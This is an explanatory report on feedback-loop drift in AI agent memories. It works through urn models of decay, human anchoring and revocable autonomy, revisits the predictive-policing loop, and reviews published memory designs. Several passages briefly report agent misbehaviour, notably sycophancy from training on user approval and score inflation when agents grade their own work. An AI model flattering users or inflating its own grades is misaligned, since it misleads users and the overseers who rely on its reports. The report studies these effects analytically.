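# Feedback loops in AI systems that drift, and three proposed safeguards: decay, human anchoring and revocable autonomy

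## How a feedback loop drifts, and what decay, anchoring and halting each do

In a feedback loop, an AI system's outputs help determine its later outputs. Such loops are common. A chatbot may keep notes on earlier conversations and consult them in the next one. A company may train a model on the answers that users liked, then have users judge the trained model's answers in turn. Developers mostly build these loops on purpose, because a system that can use its own history can improve. But a loop also carries errors forward. A wrong note leads to a wrong answer, which goes into the notes and becomes the starting point for the next answer. The result can be drift, in which the system's behaviour or stored content gradually moves away from what is true or what people intended, without anyone deciding that it should.

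Proposals for containing drift tend to rely on letting stored items fade, tying the loop to something people wrote, or keeping the power to stop it. These measures do different jobs, and the differences are visible in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### Agents and their memory

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it keeps nothing from one use to the next. An agent is a language model that takes actions in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and often a memory. This memory is text or records stored outside the model. In a step called retrieval, software selects the records that appear relevant and adds them to the model's input, leaving the model itself unchanged.

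Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, writes the cycle as two equations:

action = π(input, R(memory, input), goals)

next memory = U(memory, input, action, result, score)

In the first equation, R uses the input to retrieve some memories. The model, π, then chooses an action based on the input, those memories and its current goals. In the second equation, U is the rule for writing memory. It takes the input, the action, the result and any score for the work, and produces the memory that the next step will read. This forms a loop, because memory influences the agent's action, which in turn influences what is written to memory. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory store for many steps afterwards.

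Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent retrieves a note from last week that the test server is unreliable. It reruns the test, which happens to pass, and writes a second note that rerunning solved the problem. Next time, it finds two notes in favour of rerunning, though the program may still have a fault. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety test for agent memories, reproduces this cycle. It adds the agent's response to the memory pool after each of three rounds, so testers can see whether a flawed answer distorts later ones. A simulated user also rewards risky shortcuts and marks down safe answers that have a downside. Training a model on this kind of approval creates another feedback loop, which can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

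Feedback loops also form in less obvious ways. One is through the self-grade, a score that a model, or a closely related model, gives to its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) points out that once such a score affects which memories the agent selects or trusts, it acts as a reward, even without any retraining. Another is through consolidation, the rewriting of many stored records into shorter general lessons. These lessons are then used in place of the raw record, the unedited log of what people and the agent said, did and observed. Blocking one route may leave another open. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent write new general lessons for each task and discard them afterwards, but a discarded lesson can still influence later work through the record of the task, which stays in memory.

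### Telling drift from learning

Drift is hard to distinguish from useful learning because both change an agent's behaviour. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines memory drift as the gradual deviation of stored knowledge from ground truth. In one of its examples, an agent finds a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program and keeps it as standard procedure. The workaround succeeds, so the agent records the success and uses that record as a reason to repeat it. A good procedure would leave the same record. A legitimate update can also look like drift. When a user moves house, the new address contradicts the stored one, and a filter that rejects whatever conflicts with established memory will reject the correct address. The paper considers distinguishing drift from legitimate updates an unsolved problem.

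So only a standard outside the loop can tell the two apart, such as the user's actual address or the other program's manual. Agreement among the memories is not enough, because ten notes derived from one mistaken note will agree with each other. Lam and colleagues propose using an embedding model to turn the current memory and the truth into lists of numbers, then measuring drift as one minus their similarity. Since the truth is not available for comparison, they suggest using an unchangeable log of raw observations instead. Such a log is a better standard than a summary, but it also preserves any mistaken observations.

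### The three safeguards

Decay is a rule that lowers the influence of stored items over time unless something renews them. A great deal depends on what does the renewing. Lam and colleagues adopt this formula for the weight of a memory:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the last successful retrieval, η sets how fast the weight falls and κ sets the shape of the curve. With κ at 1, a memory that the agent has not retrieved for a time η keeps 37% of its weight. The system removes or archives a memory when its weight falls below a threshold. Because each retrieval resets t to zero, the formula is also a form of reinforcement on recall, a rule that makes an item easier to retrieve, or slower to fade, each time the system retrieves it. Real agent memories use rules of this type. Under such a rule, a memory that the agent consults daily hardly ages, whether it is true or false.

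A human anchor is something that comes from people, such as an exact instruction or human-written data, which the loop consults and cannot rewrite. If the agent may paraphrase an instruction, the instruction soon becomes part of the loop, and if retrieval never selects it, it has no effect. The unchangeable log of Lam and colleagues is similar, although it holds the agent's observations as well as people's words. They argue that checking memory against the log limits how much error accumulates. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, the total after T rewritings can reach Tε. If the system corrects its memory against the log every N rewritings, the total can reach only about Nε, plus whatever the correction misses. For a thousand rewritings and a correction every twenty, that is 20ε instead of 1,000ε. The proof assumes that the correction works, which is surely the difficult part, and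 the paper is conceptual, with no experiments.

Revocable autonomy is permission for a system to act without approval. People can withdraw this permission at any time, which stops the loop. Where possible, they also perform a rollback, a separate operation that replaces the system's current state with a saved earlier one.

### Two competing memories

The following model is an illustration made for this report, and no real system works exactly like it. An agent has one memory that a customer prefers email and another that she prefers the telephone. At each step the agent recalls one of them, with a probability proportional to its weight. Let p be the probability that the next recall is of the first memory.

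Suppose to begin with that nothing fades. Both memories start with a weight of 1, and each recall adds 1 to the memory recalled. Mathematicians know this process as a Pólya urn: someone draws a ball from an urn and puts it back together with another of the same colour. After the first recall the weights are 2 and 1, so whichever memory happened to come up first now has two chances in three of coming up again. And yet the expected share does not move. If the total weight is N, the first memory holds pN of it, and its expected share after the next recall is

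(pN + p)/(N + 1) = p

The share has no tendency to move in either direction. Each recall also shifts it less than the one before, because each adds one unit to a growing total, so the share settles at a value determined by chance. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the exact result: starting from one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In one run out of five, therefore, one memory finishes with more than nine-tenths of the recalls, and it may well be the false one. Economists call this lock-in. Larger starting weights reduce it somewhat. If both memories begin with a weight of 10, about two runs in three end with a share between 0.39 and 0.61.

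Now let both memories fade at the same rate. At every step each weight loses a fraction a, and the recalled memory receives the amount that the two have lost, so that the total stays constant. The share then follows the rule

next p = (1 − a)p + aX

where X is 1 if the agent recalled the first memory and 0 otherwise. X equals 1 with probability p, so the expected share is still p. The difference lies in the spread. A convenient measure of how open the contest remains is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split and 0 when one memory has everything. The random part of each step has variance a²p(1 − p), which raises the expected square of the share by that amount and lowers the measure by the same amount:

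expected next p(1 − p) = (1 − a²) × p(1 − p)

At a = 0.1 the factor is 0.99, so the expected value halves about every 69 steps and falls to roughly a thousandth of its starting level after 690. Eventually one memory ends up with all the recalls. Because the expected share stays constant, the chance that the first memory takes over equals its starting share. Two memories that start equal each have a 50% chance, and a false memory that starts with a fifth of the recalls has a one-in-five chance of taking over completely.

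Uniform decay drives the share p to 0 or 1, which is perhaps the reverse of what one would expect from forgetting. In the urn without decay, the average of p(1 − p) falls from 1/4 to 1/6 and stops there, because the accumulated weight of old recalls dampens each new one, and decay removes that damping. Pemantle states the general condition for urns whose additions change in size over time, which depends on the ratio of each addition to the total before it. The share is certain to end at 0 or 1 if and only if the squares of these ratios have an infinite sum. In the Pólya urn the ratios shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite, but under uniform decay they stay constant, so the sum is infinite. Faster forgetting also brings lock-in sooner, with a halving time of 17 steps at a = 0.2 and about 6,900 at a = 0.01.

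Decay alone does not prevent lock-in, and in this model it turns a partial lock-in into a complete one. Decay weakens both memories alike, leaving their relative strength unchanged, and only recall by the loop renews a memory.

An anchor changes the expected share itself. Let an outside source decide a fraction e of the recalls, and let it pick the first memory with the correct share q. If the first memory is true and the second false, q is 1. If each is right on some occasions, q lies in between. The expected gap now closes:

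expected next (p − q) = (1 − ae) × (p − q)

With a and e both at 0.1, the expected gap halves about every 69 steps from any starting point. This is an average over many runs, and single runs can still vary widely. For q = 0.7 and the same settings, the long-run standard deviation of the share around q is about 0.27. Slower forgetting, at a = 0.01, reduces it to 0.10 but makes correction take ten times as long. When q is 1, the variation eventually disappears and every run ends with the true memory.

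Decay is useful here because it lets recent guidance count for more than old mistakes, but only if there is guidance. Without decay, old recalls never lose their weight, so the anchor's corrections take effect more and more slowly. If the starting weights are 1 each and the anchor decides a tenth of the recalls, halving the expected gap takes about 2,500 recalls, and the next halving takes roughly a thousand times as long. A steady outside influence can be effective even if it is incorrect. Pemantle describes an urn in which each draw adds, say, 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, and the colours always end up even. An anchor with a wrong q would fix the share at the wrong value just as dependably.

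A halt limits the number of steps without changing these rules. From an even split with a = 0.1 and no anchor, the typical distance of the share from its starting point is 0.11 after five steps, 0.21 after twenty and 0.35 after 69. Stopping at step twenty leaves the share where it is, and a restart continues from there. Rollback returns the share to its saved value, but the same rules will then make it drift again, possibly in the other direction. Rollback also helps only if the saved state is older than the error. Once a loop has locked in, it looks settled because every recall goes to the same memory and the records all agree, so someone who watches only the loop has little reason to stop it.

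The model leaves out much of how real agents work. They hold thousands of memories and keep adding more, the wording of a request affects which memories they recall, and consolidation changes the memories' content. The chance of recall also need not be proportional to weight. Pemantle reports that when the chance is proportional to a memory's share of the weight raised to a power greater than one, as in some economic models of competing technologies, one side takes everything even without decay. Retrieval that always takes the top-ranked items is closer to that case. Perhaps the most serious simplification is that the model's loop is neutral, meaning that recall strengthens a memory but favours neither one in advance. In many real loops one option has a built-in advantage, and an anchor then has a bias to counteract.

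### An earlier case: predictive policing

Researchers used urn models to study a feedback loop in deployed software well before agents had memories. PredPol, a program that several American police forces bought, used a model of earthquake aftershocks to forecast where crime would occur from records of past incidents. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues represented two districts as two colours of ball in an urn. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn determines which district an officer visits, and a crime that the officer discovers there adds a ball of that colour. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the journalist Haskins's explanation that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs register earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas officers discover crime only where they go.

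If the two districts have equal crime rates, the urn behaves like the two memories without decay, and its final share is a random draw that depends on the starting counts. If the rates differ at all, the urn drifts towards the district with more crime. With rates of 10% and 11%, it eventually sends every patrol to the second district. Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn on data from Oakland, California, where the busiest district should have received 56.7% of patrols against the second busiest and 61.0% against a randomly chosen one. Its share moved towards 100% in both comparisons. They included decay by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round, and found similar results without it.

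Crimes that residents report act as an anchor because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Giving reports and patrol discoveries equal weight reduced the error but did not remove it. Solving the paper's equation for the Oakland rates gives long-run shares of about 60% and 66%, so the loop's drift and the reports' correction balance at a point that is still wrong.

Their correction works on the discoveries. Before a discovered crime adds a ball, the program draws a second ball from the urn, and it records the crime only if the colours differ. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the crime rates and p is the first district's share, the chances of adding a ball become

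p × λ₁ × (1 − p) for the first district

(1 − p) × λ₂ × p for the second

and these stand in the ratio of the true rates whatever p is. In plain terms, a district that receives 90% of the patrols has 90% of its discovered crimes struck from the data. The corrected urn approached the right shares, and so did PredPol itself in simulation, with a good deal of noise, when the authors filtered its input in the same way. The method presupposes that officers discover crime in proportion to its true rate, and the authors warn that it may fail otherwise. It also presupposes that each patrol brings in a fresh observation. Applied to the two memories above, the same trick would drive the recalls towards an even split whichever memory was true, since recalling a note teaches the agent nothing new about the customer.

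In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight settings. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to where recorded crime is densest. Both had feedback loops. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings. Hot-spot patrols did so in six settings when they used one month of records, and in only three when they used a year or more. PredPol's records went back as far as those of the longer hot-spot method, but only PredPol gave recent crimes more weight. This fits the idea that forgetting speeds up lock-in, though the methods also differ in other ways.

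The drift in Baltimore could also subside and resume as the pattern of real crime changed, and its direction depended on the data. PredPol drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, and mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes and ignored any deterrent effect of patrols, so their results show how the methods tend to behave more than what happened in the city. They also review a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, which used only victims' reports and still predicted too few hotspots in districts where people report less crime, as an anchor with a wrong q would.

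Los Angeles police used the product until April 2020, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Los Angeles Police Department* entry. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that the company, by then named Geolitica, would cease operations at the end of that year. The Markup also checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported. That is evidence against the forecasts' accuracy but not evidence about the feedback loop, because Plainfield officials said they never used the predictions to direct patrols. Predictive policing continues without it. Jillian Snider, in R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026), still finds promise in the practice, along with mixed results. 24 Канал's *Камеры, алгоритмы и полиция*, a Russian-language news article,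 describes a pilot that researchers and police in Sarasota, Florida, began in February 2026. Its algorithm forecasts crime to place patrols, and one aim of the pilot is to find out whether such a system is fit for practical use.

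## Agent memories that strengthen what they recall

Many agent memories have a feedback loop like PredPol's by design. Recalling a fact reinforces it, and designers hope this will preserve useful facts while the rest fade. This works to the extent that more useful facts are recalled more often. Published designs differ considerably in how strongly one retrieval affects the next.

### From recent access to access counts

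Two systems from 2023 brought the idea to agent memory. In Generative Agents, language models played the inhabitants of a simulated town, and the system ranked their memories by a weighted sum of recency, importance and relevance to the current situation. The model scored importance only once, when it stored a memory. Recency, however, favoured memories that the agent had accessed lately, so retrieving a memory made it more likely to be retrieved again. MemoryBank, a memory for companion chatbots, added exponential decay modelled on Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, and strengthened a memory whenever the chatbot recalled it. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, still call the Generative Agents rule the de facto default.

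Later designs count accesses. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, use the count in two places. It enters an importance score:

importance = α × relevance + β × f/(1 + f) + γ × recency

Here f is the number of accesses, or in practice a running count in which older accesses weigh less. The term f/(1 + f) is 0.5 after one access and 0.9 after nine, and it never exceeds 1, so heavy use has a limited effect. Recency in this formula runs from the memory's creation. A higher importance slows decay, and a memory that reaches 0.7 moves into a long-term layer. Before importance slows it further, a memory there has a half-life of about 11 days, compared with 5 in the short-term layer. Each access also raises the memory's strength v directly:

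new v = v + Δv × (1 − v) × exp(−n/N)

In this rule, Δv is the basic size of the boost, n is the number of recent accesses and N sets how quickly repeated accesses lose their effect.

In a simulation of 30 days of use, FadeMem kept 82.1% of critical facts while storing 55% of the material. Mem0, a rival memory system, kept 78.4% while storing everything. Access patterns also moved 23% of FadeMem's low-importance memories into the long-term layer, which gives a rough idea of how much reinforcement on recall can change, but not of whether those memories deserved promotion. Wei and colleagues tested versions without the two layers, without merging and without conflict handling, but none without the access term, so the access term's contribution to the result is unknown.

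Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, describes a memory for coding agents that runs on the user's own computer. Retention after a time t is exp(−t/S), and the strength S has a lower limit and otherwise follows this formula:

S = α × log(1 + accesses) + β × importance + γ × confirmations + δ × emotional salience

Because of the logarithm, the first few accesses matter most. Bhardwaj simulated 170 facts for 30 days, with 20 used daily, 50 used every third day and 100 used only on the first day. At the end, the facts used daily had a half-life of 7.8 hours and those used only on the first day had one of 1.2 hours, a 6.7-fold difference in strength. But Bhardwaj assigned these access patterns and also gave the frequently used facts higher importance and more confirmations. By the formula, access counts account for about 58% of the gap in strength. The simulation confirms that the formula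 separates frequently used facts from rarely used ones, but that result was almost certain given these inputs. The simulation didn't test whether the frequently used facts were the ones worth keeping.

Bhardwaj's design also lets decay affect retrieval. As a memory fades, the system can store its embedding, the list of numbers used for searching, with fewer bits, and a new distance measure ranks memories stored this way lower. A memory that the agent seldom retrieves would then become harder to find, so the agent would retrieve it even less. The current release stores every embedding at full precision by default, which makes this loop inactive.

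*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) builds on the neuroscience finding that a recalled memory becomes temporarily open to change. Its system, REALM, reorganises the links among the activated memories at every retrieval, rather than only changing a weight.

### One rule in full

Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, publish their constants, so their rule is easy to work through. A language model turns each turn of a conversation into short facts. Every fact starts with a weight of 1, which then falls as follows:

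weight = exp(−rate × turns since the last retrieval)

rate = base rate × exp(−0.15 × number of retrievals)

The base rate depends on the type of fact. It is 0.69 for short-lived states, 0.05 for what the paper calls active context and 0 for "core anchors", such as who the user is. When a fact's weight drops below 0.1, the system moves it from a working tier to an archive, where searches can still find it.

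If the agent never retrieves a fact of the active-context type, the fact's weight falls to 0.1 after 46 turns, when 0.05 × turns equals ln 10, or 2.303. If the agent retrieves the fact once, at turn 40, when its weight has dropped to 0.135, the retrieval resets the weight to 1 and multiplies the decay rate by exp(−0.15), or 0.86. Without another retrieval, the weight then takes 53 turns to fall to 0.1. After ten retrievals, the decay rate is 22% of its original value and the weight takes 206 turns to fall that far.

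Each retrieval thus lengthens a fact's next period of survival by 16%, and these increases compound. The published rule sets no limit on this growth, whereas FadeMem's access term levels off and Bhardwaj's grows only logarithmically. A fact retrieved twenty times lasts 925 turns, and one retrieved thirty times lasts more than 4,100. If a topic comes up in each of the first thirty turns of a long conversation and never again, its facts stay in the working tier for thousands of turns, while a fact from the same turns that the agent never retrieved leaves after 46.

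Retrieval is also an imprecise measure of whether a fact was used. The system places up to 20 facts in the model's input for each question and reinforces all of them, so a question that depends on one fact can reinforce 19 others that merely ranked well.

Core anchors are exempt from decay. Edogun and colleagues call this a policy decision, not a measurement, and reasonably argue that a fact about who someone is should not expire because nobody mentions it. The extracting model writes these facts and drops qualifiers, so they are not human anchors despite the name. For example, when a speaker calls a novel gripping, the stored fact records only that the speaker read it.

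### Reading that also writes

Edogun and colleagues note that any search changes the memory, even one by a tester or an auditor, because it resets weights and raises retrieval counts. In their own test, they put 1,985 questions to memories of ten long synthetic conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. If reinforcement had been running, the first 899 questions would have altered the memory used to answer question 900, and the final counts would have reflected the benchmark more than any real conversation. They therefore opened the memories through a read-only layer that discarded every reinforcement.

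This made the comparison fair, but it also means that their accuracy figures describe a memory with its feedback loop switched off. Their system answered 63.4% of the questions correctly, against 61.4% for a search of the plain transcript, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither figure measures how the memory would behave after months of reinforcing its own retrievals.

They tested whether the weight should influence ranking, which they said was the purpose of the decay curve. Adding it to the ranking score lowered "answer reachability", apparently a measure of how often retrieval brings the answer within reach, by 5.3 points. This is probably because many questions concern something that came up once, while the weight favours whatever came up often or recently. So by default the weight does not affect ranking and only determines which facts stay in the working tier. They were also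 cautious because the system collects reinforcements and writes them in groups to keep searches fast, so a ranking that used the weight could depend on when the last group was written. The 5.3-point drop comes from that one measure, not from the paired comparison of right and wrong answers behind most of their results.

This default probably matters more for drift than the decay constants do, because it removes the direct path from one recall to the next. A weaker path remains. The system searches both tiers on every question, producing up to two ranked lists from the working tier and three from the archive. A fact's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists that contain it. Since the archive holds a copy of everything, a fact in the working tier can appear in all five lists, but a demoted fact can appear in only three. If the system counts the two copies as one fact, as the formula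 implies, a working-tier fact that ranks twentieth in every list scores 5/80, or 0.063, while a demoted fact that ranks first in all three of its lists scores 3/61, or 0.049. A fact that loses weight can therefore still drop out of the answer, but Edogun and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Demotion would have been more severe in an early version, which searched the archive only when the working tier returned nothing convincing. A later version dropped that condition because it had never usefully applied.

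### How concentrated memory use becomes

*Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, a conference paper by Song and Cai (2027), reports the most direct measurements of concentration. Its main test world is an artificial network of states, such as rooms, with actions that lead from one to another. The agent stores each move it makes and retrieves stored moves to predict where its next action will lead. To isolate the effect of the retrieval rule, Song and Cai had the agent move at random and tried four rules on the same kind of network.

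They measured how concentrated the accesses were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if the agent accesses all memories equally often and approaches 1 if one memory out of very many gets every access. For four memories with 1, 1, 1 and 7 accesses, it is 0.45. The results below are for a scale-free network, where a few states have far more links than the rest.

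| Retrieval rule | Gini coefficient | Accesses of the most-used memory, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.350 | 5 times |
| Most recent memories | 0.584 | 17 times |
| Memories of matching states, without preference | 0.595 | 17 times |
| Memories of matching states, favouring frequent ones | 0.633 | 38 times |

The coefficient starts at 0.350 because even a random walk passes through well-connected states more often. It then rises by 0.283. Retrieval without any preference for frequent memories accounts for 0.245 of that rise, and reinforcing frequent memories adds the remaining 0.038, or 13%. Reinforcement has a larger effect on the most-used memory, more than doubling its lead.

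Favouring frequent memories accounts for 5% to 19% of the rise in concentration on four of the five networks, and for 59% on the fifth, a mixed type where concentration was lowest overall. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, this evidence suggests that removing every access count from an agent's memory would remove only part of the concentration. On the other four networks, most of it arises because the model's input has room for a limited number of memories, which are chosen according to the agent's current situation.

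Song and Cai also let a language model choose the moves, and the busiest tenth of memories received 43.8% of accesses, slightly less than the 47.7% under a random walk. The extreme values differed because access counts with the language model were heavy-tailed, meaning very large counts were much more common than in a bell-shaped distribution. This heavy tail passed their statistical test on three of four networks.

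Concentration matters more if it harms the neglected memories. Song and Cai report that predictions about rarely visited states go wrong more often, and they suggest that errors accumulate there because those states receive little space in the model's input. Their own comparison makes this explanation doubtful. They measured the error rate on the less-visited half of the states under eight memory designs. A cache of frequent memories was wrong every time (an error rate of 1.000), but so was an agent that received its entire history, so retrieval cannot have been the only problem. The first time an agent acts in a state, its history contains no record of what happens next, and these first visits make up most of the test for states visited only once or twice.

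### When frequent use is a good guide

Psychology provides a serious case for these designs. In his rational analysis of human memory, John Anderson treated forgetting as a sensible prediction about what a person will need. In 1991 he and Lael Schooler examined newspaper headlines, speech to children and the senders of emails. They found that the more often and more recently a word or sender had appeared, the more likely it was to appear again. A memory that makes frequent and recent items easiest to recall therefore suits its environment, and most people would want an assistant to remember the name of a colleague they work with every day better than the name of a hotel from last spring.

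Song and Cai provide some support for this in agents. Their memory controller gives more of the model's input to highly ranked memories and summarises the rest. They compared it with versions that divided the space evenly, shuffled the ranking or reversed it, all at about 156 tokens (units of text) per step. The overall error rate was 0.214 with the original ranking, 0.236 with the even division and 0.267 with the reversed ranking. The original ranking also had the lowest error rate on rarely visited states, at 0.805 against 0.861 for the even division. Because the ranking reflects relevance as well as past moves, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, but it does suggest that ignoring past use increases errors.

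Feeding retrieval results back into memory can also save work. *Memory Tax* (2026), a study of what agents gain and lose by keeping a memory, describes a system that stored past queries with the evidence they had turned up. When a later question resembled an earlier one, the system could immediately use evidence that had taken several rounds of searching to find, and the paper reports that this helped.

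However, the analogy with Anderson's argument is weak in one respect. The word frequencies that Anderson and Schooler counted did not depend on anyone's recall, since a newspaper does not print a word more often because a reader remembered it. An agent's access count depends partly on how the agent already weights its memories. Repeated retrievals carry information about the user when the user asks about the same project every morning, but they reflect little more than the weight when a fact appears in every search because its weight is high. A raw total of retrievals mixes the two, and none of the formulas above separates them. In the two-memory model, recall brings in no outside information, so reinforcement amplifies chance differences between the memories.

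### Concentration without bias, and bias without concentration

How concentrated an agent's retrievals are does not show whether its memories are accurate. An agent may rely all day on one correct address, or spread its retrievals evenly over a hundred false notes. Song and Cai measured the distribution of accesses in a world where every stored move was a true observation, so they could not have found a false memory being retrieved more and more often. Wei, Bhardwaj and Edogun also did not track how errors spread through reinforcement.

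Chergui and colleagues come closer to measuring bias. In their simulation, one agent tries to save energy in a mobile network, another tries to reduce delays, and both consult a shared memory of earlier settings and outcomes. They define a Retrieval Bias Index that compares what the memory returns with what a balanced sample of its contents would return. The index is 0 when the two agree. It was 9.62 for a memory that always returned the latest episodes, nearly all due to neglect of older episodes, and 0.76 for their corrected design.

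They also argue that such a skew reinforces itself. If retrieval favours past successes, the agents see too few failures, choose settings based on that skewed record and store the results in the same memory. This account is plausible and has the same form as the policing loop. But the experiments compare designs without tracking the index as the skew grows, and they use a fixed procedure in place of the language model. In a related test in Simsek's *When to Forget* (2026), retrieval guided by each memory's record of success did not collapse onto a few memories, though the test world was synthetic and the memories' true usefulness never changed.

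Chergui and colleagues froze a memory in which the ratio of relevant successes to failures was 9.9 to 1, then gave failures increasing extra weight in retrieval. The ratio among the retrieved records fell as predicted at first, but it stopped at 1.6 to 1 because the candidates contained no more failures to retrieve. Reweighting can only correct a bias while the neglected records still exist. Decay that deletes seldom-recalled records removes the ones needed for later correction, which is an argument for Edogun's searchable archive.

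A biased sample does not always lead to worse decisions. Chergui and colleagues measured how far each design's choices lay from a fair compromise between the two agents. The design with the lowest index came closest, at 4.66. But a linked-note memory called A-MEM, which had the second-highest index, came next at 4.82, followed by the memory of latest episodes at 4.89. The paper describes the rankings by index and by distance as close, but these figures don't seem to support that. Balancing the sample is also a design choice, and an agent that needs today's traffic level may be right to prefer recent records.

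### A bonus for neglected memories

Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, start from the concern that memories with past retrievals get more chances to gain credit, and they add a correction. MEMOIR gives credit more selectively than Edogun's rule. After each answer, it calculates what share of a retrieved memory's words reappear in the answer, and raises the memory's importance in proportion, with less credit for memories further down the ranking. Retrieval alone earns nothing. The system then adds a bonus to every memory's ranking score:

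bonus = 0.05 × √(log(1 + t)/(1 + n))

Here t is the number of questions so far and n is the number of times the system has retrieved this memory. The formula comes from the study of gambling machines with unknown odds. A player who always uses the machine with the best record may never discover a better one, so it helps to favour machines with few trials. After 190 questions, roughly the number asked in tests of each memory store, the bonus is 0.11 for a memory never retrieved and 0.03 for one retrieved ten times. If the bonus brings up an irrelevant memory, that memory gains no importance and its bonus shrinks by 29% after the first retrieval.

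The bonus is small compared with the credit it is meant to balance. Importance can rise to 1, which doubles the part of the score that comes from similarity to the question. A memory with a similarity of 0.6 and full importance therefore scores 1.2, while a memory that the system has never retrieved scores at most 1.11 from similarity and the bonus, even if it matches the question perfectly. Keyword matches and some smaller terms can change the order, but the bonus by itself mainly makes a difference when scores are already close.

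Anand and colleagues tested the parts on 1,905 LoCoMo questions. They measured the share of necessary memories that appeared among the top five results, which was 58.82% without feedback. Credit without the bonus raised this share by 0.42 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. Credit with the bonus raised it by 1.13 points (95% interval 0.21 to 2.05). When the system gave credit only for answers in which the model had high confidence, the gain was 1.50 points overall and 7.17 points on multi-hop questions, which require facts from several parts of a conversation.

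These figures are consistent with a benefit from the bonus but do not establish one. The relevant difference is the 0.71 points between credit with and without the bonus, which Anand and colleagues did not test separately. Their retrieval ablations also include no run with the bonus alone. They say that the bonus repairs lock-in, but their evidence is better recall of the necessary memories. Comparing Gini coefficients with and without the bonus would have been a more direct test.

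The bonus gives neglected memories a chance to be used but does not check whether they are true. A memory gains credit when its words match the agent's own answer, so a false memory gains credit if the agent repeats it confidently, much as scores can inflate when agents grade their own work. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that confident mistakes may reinforce irrelevant evidence.

Anand and colleagues also tried adding decay to the credit. Compared with the same credit rule without decay, recall fell by only 0.28 points overall but by 5.92 on multi-hop questions. Decay had pushed down the ranking of facts that may go unused for ten sessions and then be needed to connect others in an answer. They therefore let importance rise but never fall. For facts that have gone out of date, MEMOIR has a separate operation that retires the older of two conflicting statements without deleting it. FadeMem,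 which relies on decay, did slightly better than Mem0 on multi-hop questions from the same benchmark, scoring 29.43 against 28.37, but that comparison is between two whole systems, so the MEMOIR result is a more direct test of decay.

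## Memories retired because they are out of date or unhelpful

An agent may keep looking up a customer's old address long after she has moved, so lack of use is a poor sign that a fact is no longer true. Some designs therefore retire a memory because newer evidence contradicts it (as in MEMOIR), because tasks fail when the agent uses it, or because that kind of fact soon goes out of date.

### Counting successes and failures

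Simsek proposes a score called Memory Worth, which needs two counters per memory. After each task, the system adds to the success counter of every memory it had retrieved if the task succeeded, and to the failure counters if it failed. The retrieved memories share one unit of credit, either equally or in proportion to how well each matched the request. The score is then

Memory Worth = successes / (successes + failures)

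and a memory with no record gets 0.5. The system keeps both counts because the ratio hides the amount of evidence. Counts of 80 and 20 give the same 0.8 as counts of 8 and 2, but rest on ten times as much experience. In the main experiment, Simsek left memories with fewer than ten retrievals unclassified and treated a score below 0.4 as low.

Suppose an agent has used a customer's phone number in 100 tasks, of which 90 succeeded, and each use counts as one unit for simplicity. The customer then changes her number, so every later use fails. After n failures the score is 90/(100 + n), which drops below 0.4 only at the 126th failure. A newer memory with nine successes and one failure would drop below 0.4 at the 13th. A memory with a long, good record can therefore stay above 0.4 long after it has become wrong, much as old recalls slow the anchor's corrections in the urn without decay. Simsek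 suggests a moving average that discounts old results, but the mathematical guarantee would then be lost.

That guarantee is a proof that, over unlimited tasks, the score converges to the probability that a task succeeds given that the agent retrieved the memory. The proof assumes that the memory always has some minimum chance of retrieval, that each retrieval carries a minimum weight, and that the success rate with the memory stays constant. It sets no limit on how many retrievals a good estimate takes. Simsek also assumes that retrieval and success are independent given the history. Taken literally, this would make the score useless, since every memory would have the same success rate as tasks in general. But the proof does not seem to need this assumption, at least when the retrieved memories share credit equally, because the constant success rate is enough without it.

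Even a perfect estimate of this probability would not show that the memory helped. In one of Simsek's simulations, easy tasks had a base success rate of 78% and hard ones 28%. If an agent retrieved a useless note only on easy tasks, and a useful note only on hard tasks, where it raised success from 28% to 38%, their scores after 100 uses each would be about 0.78 and 0.38. The system would then retire the useful note. The simulation produced this kind of reversal. With random retrieval, the rank correlation between score and true usefulness reached 0.89 after 10,000 tasks, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite. When some of the most useful memories appeared only on hard tasks, the correlation was about −0.33, and counting only hard tasks raised it to just 0.14.

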